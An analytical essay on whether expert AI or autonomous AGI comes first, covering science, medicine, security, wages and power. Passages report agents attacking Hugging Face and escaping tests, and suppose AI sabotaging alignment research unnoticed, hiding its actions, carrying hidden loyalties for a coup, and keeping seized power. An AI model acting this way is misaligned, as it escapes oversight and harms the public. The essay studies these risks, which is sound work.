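
Attention is the scarce resource in some fields. arXiv, the largest server for papers that journals haven't yet reviewed, relies on volunteers to screen submissions. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when staff and moderators also had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month.

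The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of published science now depends on how many papers volunteers can screen rather than on how much science people do. That is fair, but readers would face the same limit if arXiv accepted everything. A cap on each author's submissions also can't hold down the total while more people submit. Submissions were higher still in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

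In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, the pressure is now on careers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, by three MIT graduate students (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

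Many young mathematicians feel they have to use AI, even if they dislike it, because they fear falling behind in a job market where hiring committees count papers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than half of those who use AI for research dislike doing so, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. The number of papers means less once a few hundred dollars of computing can produce a theorem, so hiring committees will need other evidence of ability, such as how well a candidate explains a proof or chooses a problem.

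The survey spread from one department to others by word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also records what young mathematicians expect, and most of them haven't left the field. But those expectations can hurt mathematics even if they turn out to be wrong, because students who leave this year won't be there to supervise new mathematicians in 2040.

### When two heads are better than one

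There is often a period when a person and an AI working together do better than either alone. Some writers on AI strategy call this a cyborg period. It begins when the AI becomes useful and ends when the person no longer adds anything, as happened in chess. Fields enter and leave this period at different times, so surgery could still be in it long after translation has left.

Expert AI stops depending on people's judgment when they can no longer improve on its answers. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those. The doctor improves on the AI only if she settles more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she has to settle more than 96% of them correctly. She may be as good a doctor as before and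 still make the team less accurate by overruling the AI.

Doctors don't always use AI advice well. Autor describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of them. Their diagnoses didn't improve. They often overruled the AI when its predictions were confident, and deferred to it when its predictions were uncertain and their own judgement was better.

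A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, shows that AI can help radiologists detect a larger share of cancers with less work. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work for the radiologists.

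The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening is meant to reduce interval cancers, which appear between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. By these figures, for every 100 interval cancers in the ordinary screening group, screening found 282 cancers. The corresponding numbers with AI were 88 and 363, so doctors found about 18% more cancers in total. Since the trial assigned women at random, the AI group presumably didn't have more cancer to begin with. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, and others might never have caused harm.

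Even so, this is the best-measured case of an artificial expert inside a human process. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own. Much of the saving came from using the AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. This use of the AI may also explain why the Swedish radiologists did better than those in the experiment, who were given an opinion and had to judge how far to trust it.

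Scientists also still direct much of what AI does for them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed greater expertise. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to build a set of tools for exact calculations, which turned out to have uses in ecology and population genetics. Many of the connections to these fields were correct but of little scientific interest until specialists suggested better questions.

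### How an adviser gains authority

Public decisions are harder because the results arrive slowly and people disagree about which results are good. A town council might ask an AI whether to build a flood barrier. The AI may estimate the chance of a flood better than any hydrologist, but the councillors can't check the estimate, and the flood may not come for forty years. They could check the AI's record on forecasts that can be tested sooner, such as next month's river level. But that record wouldn't help them decide how much to spend on protecting the town's poorest street, which is a question for the people who will pay.

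Accuracy alone might not give an AI much authority, since good forecasters have existed for years and governments mostly ignore them. But an AI could also gain authority it hasn't earned by being persuasive. If councils start to follow AI advice routinely, they will probably begin with small decisions that they can reverse.

Medicine already has a formal version of this process. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review explains in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

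1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews every prescription afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

If the AI makes no serious mistake with 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% level of confidence). After 500 patients without a mistake, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which is reassuring for acne cream but wouldn't be for a blood thinner. To show that an AI makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, the company would need a doctor to review about 30,000 cases and find no such mistake. The AI's permissions should therefore expand quickly where mistakes are mild and common, and very slowly where they are rare and deadly.

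At the first stage Nolla's AI is an artificial expert, and by the third it is autonomous within a narrow field. Utah has already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines. If many regulators copy this staged method, the expert-first order could end through a long series of small permissions, each backed by good evidence, and nobody would have to decide whether AI in general should stop being an adviser.

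### Answers that are dangerous in themselves

A society that keeps every AI in an advisory role can still suffer serious harm, because some answers are dangerous no matter who acts on them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a technology can change the world without being general. Nuclear weapons have a single use, yet they permanently changed relations between the great powers. An AI that only answered questions could have a similar effect if it gave a dangerous answer.

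Cryptography is the clearest candidate. The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on certain calculations taking too long for anyone to finish. In most cases nobody has proved that they must be slow, and people believe it because they have looked for a fast method and failed to find one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a similar belief, and AI refuted it in October. A fast method for breaking a widely used cipher would be a few pages of mathematics that any competent programmer could turn into software.

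OpenAI and Anthropic have already found weaknesses. They informed the US government, and The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

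Outsiders can't judge that claim while the findings are secret, and publishing them could create the threat. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories will make the same discoveries. That is a strong reason to replace weak ciphers early, since replacement takes years and an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists.

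The effects are already visible in ordinary software flaws. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, or about 1,400. If that share has not changed since 2025, the number they exploit has roughly doubled.

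Finding software flaws has become much faster, but people still have to write, test and install the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, with 217 listed as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, or about one repair for every 23 flaws. The maintainers are often volunteers, like arXiv's moderators.

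A software flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair. In October the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. If repairs catch up with discoveries, the same AI tools should eventually make software safer, since each fixed flaw leaves one fewer for attackers to find.

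### Who will still be able to check?

People may also lose the skills they need to use an artificial expert safely. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports early evidence of this from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in only 22.4% of patients when working without it. The doctors were experienced, so poor training doesn't explain the drop. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed.

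Beginners could lose more, because they may never acquire the skill. Professionals learn judgement through years of supervised practice, much of it on routine cases that AI can now handle. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Beane and Anthony, who found that junior analysts in investment banks grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that juniors used to do. The bank saves money immediately, but the analysts miss training that nobody had accounted for.

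The mathematician Tarik Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so people must have ample opportunity to study it no matter what machines can prove. Even someone who rejects this argument because they care only about true theorems would need people who can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended, a skill people learn by doing mathematics.

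A widespread loss of skill is still a prediction, and it would be hard to notice early. Suppose careers in a profession last 30 years and it starts to train half as many newcomers. After ten years, a third of its members have retired and half of those have been replaced, so the profession is only a sixth smaller. Most of the experienced people are still there, and with AI's help the work may be going better than ever. After 30 years, the profession is half its original size, and everyone left has spent a whole career with an AI adviser. The law might still require a toxicologist to sign off on every drug, but by then few toxicologists might be able to find a mistake in the AI's report.

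## How does society change if autonomous AGI comes first or soon after?

People influence employers and governments through laws and votes, and also by doing work that both need. Autonomous AGI would remove much of that need. A law could still require a toxicologist's signature on every drug, but she would have little bargaining power if the company needed her for nothing else. If autonomous AGI arrives before artificial experts have changed institutions, or within a year or two of their arrival, workers and voters will have had almost no time to prepare.

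### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding a column of figures ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, although a child can do it. Machines can do every task below a certain rank, and that limit rises as computing power grows. In this model, AGI arrives when the limit passes the highest-ranked task that people do. These tasks include physical work, so their AGI is more capable than autonomous AGI as defined at the start.

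The tasks depend on one another. A hospital that doubles its X-ray machines treats few extra patients unless it also has more people to set the bones. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output *Y* is

*Y* = *A* / (*s*²/*K* + (1 − *s*)²/*L*)

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. The formula applies until *s* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Beyond that point a worker is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital, and further automation changes nothing.

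The simulations start with *s* at 61%, *K* at 4.6, *L* at 1 and *A* at ½, which gives workers about two thirds of all income. These are the wages at other values of *s* and *K*.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why wages can rise before they fall. At first, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable because there is more of everything else to combine them with. Later, people who have lost their old tasks crowd into the few that are left. With capital unchanged, wages reach the bottom when machines can do 82% of tasks, so pay can collapse while people are still needed for the other 18%.

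The speed of automation matters as much as its final level. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 61% to 80% before firms can add capital, the wage falls by more than half, but if capital doubles in the meantime, the wage rises by about a fifth. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
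|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, and output grows about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

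The last scenario may be the closest to autonomous AGI that is good at computer work but has no capable robots. Workers in that scenario become scarce again once the economy has built enough machines for them to work with, but they wait nine years for a decent wage. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, likewise stresses that wages depend on how hard the remaining tasks are and how fast AI advances.

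The numbers are illustrations. After wages collapse, output in the two AGI scenarios grows 18% a year, far faster than any large economy has ever grown. The model also assumes a single household that owns all the capital, so it can lose its wages and still grow rich. In reality, the people who lose their wages often don't own the machines. In one extension of the model, AI also speeds up technological progress, and even the collapsed wage grows because it rises with productivity. In another, growth runs into a shortage of land or minerals, and wages do worse.

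Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government could achieve by holding automation back. In the 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would wait until year 14 and then slow automation down, which would keep wages growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually grow to almost everything the economy could have produced.

### What people earn when AI can do everything essential

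Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks at the long run, when AI can do any work given enough computing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and judging court cases may be supplementary. As computing power grows, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

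If AI can do every kind of work, nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If $30 of computing can replace an hour of an accountant's time, no employer will pay her more than $30 for that hour, however rich the country becomes. As computing grows, wages become a smaller share of all income, even if pay doesn't fall. Suppose that all human labour is worth 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 100 units of computing, wages make up half of all income. With 900 units they make up a tenth, and with 9,900 a hundredth.

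Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He imagines some workers withdrawing to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they used to. If they could earn more there, the wider economy would be wasting their labour. But the earlier economy in his proof has no computing at all, so he is comparing AGI with people working unaided. In Korinek and Suh's example, unaided workers would earn 0.50, the same as after the collapse. The starting wage in that example is higher, at 1.40, because workers have machines to work with and production still requires their labour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, reasonably doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

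Restrepo also finds that how automation proceeds depends on what limits it. If computing is scarce, AI takes over work gradually, starting with whatever needs the least computing, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, each new method replaces people as soon as it works. Workers with skills AI still lacks may earn a large wage premium for a while, then lose it suddenly.

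Computing could be very scarce when the first AGI appears. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If an AI worker needed as much computing as a brain, they could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Google DeepMind, estimates that effective computing, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, computers could replace ten billion people after five to seven years. The wait would be shorter if AI needs less computing than a brain, as it already does for arithmetic.

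Thompson and colleagues expect high costs to slow the replacement of workers. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But costs have recently fallen much faster for language models. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI worker that cost $1 million a year to run would cost about $77,000 a year later and $6,000 the year after that. High costs would then delay the replacement of most office workers by only a year or two, unless newer models needed far more computing.

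Genewein and colleagues suggest that society may go through a series of transformations instead of one sudden change when AGI arrives. They add that the tasks AI still can't do would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

Rulers depend on people's cooperation as much as employers do. In March 1920 the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with rebel troops and declared himself chancellor of Germany. Workers went on strike across the country, many civil servants refused his orders, and he gave up after four days. If Kapp could have run the railways and ministries with AI, the strike would have hurt him much less.

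*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes three ways for a few people to take power with advanced AI:

- A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone with access to training could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which they would keep when armies and ministries adopted them.
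- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the coup, design weapons or break into computers.

AI would also make a coup easier to hide. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people because AI does the rest of the work, that chance is about 90%.

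The danger is greatest where armed forces have already automated their weapons and supplies. Elsewhere, plotters would still have to win over soldiers, because software alone can't occupy a parliament. Competition between AI companies also gives some protection, since a court or a newspaper could use a rival's model to look for signs of a plot. That protection would weaken if AI sped up one company's research so much that its rivals fell far behind.

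Developers can also train AI to refuse illegal orders. This could work better than relying on soldiers' consciences, or much worse. Among 1,000 soldiers there are usually some who will refuse to fire on a crowd, but 1,000 copies of one model have the same training, so they would probably all refuse or all obey.

A reader commenting on the report's LessWrong post describes a further risk. Plotters who relied on AI to seize power would have few people left to control that AI. If it was misaligned, meaning it had aims its makers didn't intend, it could keep the power for itself.

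### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a plot or a sudden takeover. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry has AI draft its laws because the drafts are better. Each decision is sensible, but together they reduce institutions' need for people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need is part of why institutions have served people fairly well. As it disappears, votes and consumer choices lose much of their force.

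A government that got 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20% from AI companies couldn't survive a long general strike. If the proportions were reversed, it could outlast the strike but would depend on keeping the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this second kind of government to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to keep the public productive or content. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves used to die out, but it could spread indefinitely if AI did the work.

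*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. A few people would likely become extremely rich while most others lost influence. The post also argues that the leaders of a few countries and companies probably wouldn't let competition strip them of power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

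The objection succeeds against the claim that nobody would remain in charge, but it does little to reassure people who own almost nothing. Ownership may also be less secure than it seems. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep assuming some other institution will solve the problem. When they are told that people will lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income, but they don't explain why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do so.

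In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett uses the same aristocrats to argue that a peaceful loss of power could be good, since few people now regret their decline. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most aristocrats' descendants could take jobs in the new economy and vote in a democracy that needed its citizens. People whom AI outperformed at everything would have no similar way to regain income or influence. Barnett also counts AI systems' interests along with people's, so his argument depends partly on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

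*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and an interruption would give people even more time. But a society unprepared for autonomous AGI may not have that time. If wages collapse within three years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, workers would have to negotiate a new system of income after losing their ability to strike. They would get better terms by negotiating earlier, while employers still needed them.

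### Less time to learn from weak agents

A short interval would also leave less time to make AI safe. Researchers can learn a lot from agents that misbehave while they are too weak to do much harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR quickly published its investigation, in August. But suppose finding the cause of such behaviour takes six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agents will by then be able to do tasks about three times as long as the agents studied could. If progress is twice as fast, the tasks will be ten times as long.

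Artificial experts could help with alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines millions of AI systems working on the problem for years at more than 100 times human speed. If the first experts are aligned well enough, each generation can help to align the next. If they aren't, they may do poor work or sabotage the research without anyone noticing. If autonomous AGI arrived only a few months after them, people would have little chance to find out which was happening.

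The AI experts of 2026 would also help unevenly. They are excellent at proofs, which could support the kind of formal guarantees Bengio's group wants. But METR found that no model had designed a useful evaluation, which researchers need to find out whether an AI is safe. If the interval were short, AI would probably speed up building stronger systems more than judging them.

Early autonomy would also have benefits, most obviously faster growth. An economy that doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth would double in just over four at 18%, and cures for some diseases might come decades sooner. Ide and Talamàs also found that autonomous AI raises output much more than AI that only advises. But the size of the gain is uncertain. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) show that published forecasts range from a few percent over a decade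 to explosive growth, largely because many AI researchers assume AGI will arrive and most economists don't. They also argue that explosive growth could be disastrous for the environment, since people tend to use efficiency gains to produce and consume more.

A better argument for early autonomy is that society could learn to handle agents while they are still mediocre. If developers had limited AI to giving advice until it was better than any human hacker, and only then turned it into agents, the first agents to escape from a test would have been far harder to stop than those that escaped in July 2026. Courts, insurers and security teams also learn mostly from real incidents, so they would learn things from a long period with clumsy agents that they couldn't learn from an expert chatbot's advice.

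This argument supports autonomy arriving well before great expertise. That order is no longer likely, because AI already surpasses specialists in parts of mathematics and has found weaknesses in cryptography. An agent that became reliable in 2027 would have those abilities from the start. Some lessons from weak agents may also not apply to stronger ones, which could be better at hiding what they are doing.

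### Early signs, and a dispute over control

The models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo both predict that workers will get a smaller share of national income, so a falling share in the United States could be an early sign of AI's effects. It would be weak evidence, because the share had been declining for decades before language models appeared, and it also falls when profits rise for other reasons.

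Productivity is a better test. In Korinek and Suh's example, raising the share of automated tasks from 61% to 80% without adding capital halves wages and raises output by about 30%. American output per hour usually grows by 1% to 3% a year, so a jump of that size would be easy to notice.

Call-centre employment is another sign to watch, since chatbots are good at answering customers' questions. A fall there wouldn't by itself mean that wages in general were about to collapse, because people could still move to other work.

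Healthy wages today would also be weak evidence that wages will stay healthy. Wages rise slightly at first in the 20-year scenario, and Restrepo's specialists earn a premium until AI can do the last of their tasks. Workers could therefore earn normal or even excellent pay shortly before wages collapse.

We also can't tell from economic figures how much control people will choose to keep. Mills reported for Axios in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think people will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it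 "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that completes a task. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, on the news site Ya Libnan, reports that he thinks more independence for AI is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and would save many lives. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses and to restrict its ability to develop stronger AI on its own.

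The distinction is sensible, but a country could reject government by AI and still arrive at something like it by delegating one task at a time. Suppose a city lets an AI decide 50,000 applications for housing aid. Each decision is a task, but if the rules leave room for judgement, together they amount to a housing policy that no councillor chose. The dispute shows what these executives are willing to say in public, and all of them work for companies that profit when customers let AI do more.

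The table compares an expert-first order that has a long interval with an autonomy-first order, or a very short interval.

| | Expert-first, long interval | Autonomy-first, or a very short interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Less knowledgeable workers gain and top specialists lose, if advice is cheap | They may rise briefly, then fall towards the cost of having AI do the same work |
| Bargaining power | People can still strike, resign or refuse an order | Owners of AI need far fewer people to cooperate |
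| Time to adapt | Years or decades, if institutions use them | Possibly less than three years before wages collapse, or longer if computing is scarce |
| Main dangers | Dangerous answers, lost skills and advice that nobody can check | Coups, a gradual loss of influence and misaligned agents that act before anyone understands them |

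## Can the order be steered, and should it be?

A long interval between artificial experts and autonomous AGI would give workers, voters and safety researchers time to prepare, but it is unclear whether anyone can arrange one. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which addresses the problem most directly, argues that people preparing for AI should work out which large changes will come first, because early changes affect what anyone can do about later ones. It also suggests that people may be able to change the order.

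### Three paths to advanced AI

Forethought compares three hypothetical paths:

- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI systems very quickly. Extremely advanced agents then appear in a world much like the present one.
- **Turbocharged economy.** AI carries out larger and larger tasks, and many industries grow faster. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. There are more billionaires, many workers lose their jobs, and an intelligence explosion begins only later.
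- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. It works in the background of platforms they already use, and more independent systems join it gradually.

The silent path is an extreme case of the autonomy-first order, and epistemics first is close to the expert-first order. On the turbocharged path, expertise and autonomy rise together, but people get practice with mediocre agents before better ones arrive.

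Each path calls for different preparation. Before a silent explosion, the most useful work might be getting AI ready to do safety research or preparing an agreed slowdown. In a turbocharged economy, voters would care much more about AI, so bold laws might pass, but governments might also fall behind private companies. If epistemics came first, governments would understand their situation better, and large agreements that look hopeless today might become possible. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka, who co-wrote the article, warns that people who plan for "present reality + AGI" could find most of their preparation worthless.

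Forethought also thinks people today have an advantage in influencing the early changes, because they can predict these better than later ones and nobody else will get the chance to influence them. More people will work on the later changes, and probably a great deal of AI labour will too.

### The case for attending only to AGI

One reply is that AGI matters so much more than anything before it that the earlier changes are a distraction. Forethought considers two beliefs that could justify this view. One is that AGI will arrive before weaker systems have had much effect. The other is that a person's work matters most on the silent path, where the stakes are enormous, the surrounding conditions are predictable and few others are paying attention.

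Forethought finds neither belief convincing. Technologies rarely advance in one leap, so systems weaker than AGI should be capable enough to change a lot. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the article, adds that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. About a billion people used chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT appeared.

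Events in 2026 mostly support Forethought on the first belief. AI has already changed mathematics and computer security, well before autonomous AGI. But most hospitals and courts work much as they did two years ago, and AI could still become autonomous before they adjust. Forethought's list of possible early changes leaves out pure mathematics, which shows how hard the order is to predict.

The belief that the control of advanced AI is neglected has become harder to defend, since company employees, the White House and the British prime minister all took up the issue in the second half of the year. Someone inside a leading company might still have unusual influence on the silent path, but few people hold such jobs.

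### Bostrom's preferred order

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive is much older than today's AI. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Superintelligence* he added that if science continues, people will probably develop every important technology eventually. Blocking one for ever is therefore unlikely to work, but people may be able to change what else exists when it arrives.

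Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not the reverse. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the world has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is only 20%, because superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology if it goes well.

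The same reasoning doesn't automatically favour artificial experts. Suppose expert AI carries a 5% risk of its own, perhaps by helping someone design a virus, and autonomous AGI carries a 20% risk if it comes first. Suppose also that an AGI that went well would remove the danger from expert AI. If several years with artificial experts halved the risk from AGI to 10%, the total risk would be 14.5%, which is better than 20%. If those years only reduced it to 18%, the total would be 22.1%, and building AGI first would have been safer. With these numbers, the expert-first order is safer only if it brings the risk from AGI below about 16%.

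Another difficulty is that developing one technology can lead to another, a link Bostrom called "technology coupling". He asked whether scientists should hurry to copy human brains in software, in the hope that such copies would be safer than other AI. He worried that the research might instead produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, which could be more dangerous. Artificial experts and autonomous AGI are tightly coupled because the same general models supply both. Money spent on making such a model a better chemist may also make it a better agent.

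### Who would have to cooperate

The main proposals differ in what they would delay or speed up, and in how many people have to go along with them.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who has to cooperate | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing, with strict liability | Delays AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous | Developers, chip makers and data centres, and eventually both the United States and China | Better algorithms make the limits obsolete |
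| An AI without goals | Speeds up expertise that doesn't bring agency with it | Donors, and companies willing to use it | It arrives too late, or users build agents from it |
| Tools for forecasting, coordination and checking | Speeds up society's ability to handle later AI | Funders and users | A government or company gets them first and keeps them |
| Tools for slowing all leading developers together | Makes a later delay possible | The US government, then other governments | Nobody agrees to use them |
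| A waiting period before new models do AI research | Delays the automation of AI research | Every leading developer | Developers evade it, or foreign rivals ignore it |
| An international agreement on human control | Speeds up common standards, with no delay of its own | G20 governments and AI developers | The wording is vague and breaches have no penalty |

### Limits on the dangerous combination

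Aguirre would make autonomous AGI hard to build and leave developers free to build tools. He proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total computing behind any AI output, more than any developer had used to train a model by March 2025. A second limit would cap a system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, which equals the computing of 100 to 10,000 human brains by the estimates that Restrepo cites. Aguirre intends the limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, and admits that they are too blunt to stop AGI unless governments set them very low.

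Against AGI, he relies more on liability. If a highly capable, general and autonomous system caused harm, its makers would have to pay even if nobody could prove they had been careless. An injured person could sue any company responsible, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Some executives could face criminal charges. These rules would not apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. It would then be liable only if the developer was at fault. This would give every company a financial reason to sell tools instead of agents.

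A general model makes that exemption difficult to apply. GPT-6 Astra is fairly passive as a chatbot, but much less so when it runs in a loop with access to a bank account. The exemption would have to apply to the whole system a customer uses, including its software and permissions. A court would also have to decide who is responsible when a customer adds the loop. Aguirre suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would weaken the link between expertise and agency, but would probably also make the adviser less useful.

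The limits on computing would be easier to enforce than most rules about software. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could build chips that connect only to approved partners, or that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A chip that answers a signed message within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

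But the limits would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted computing would fit under the limit after two and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and Aguirre himself warns that it is very hard to withdraw a capability once people have it.

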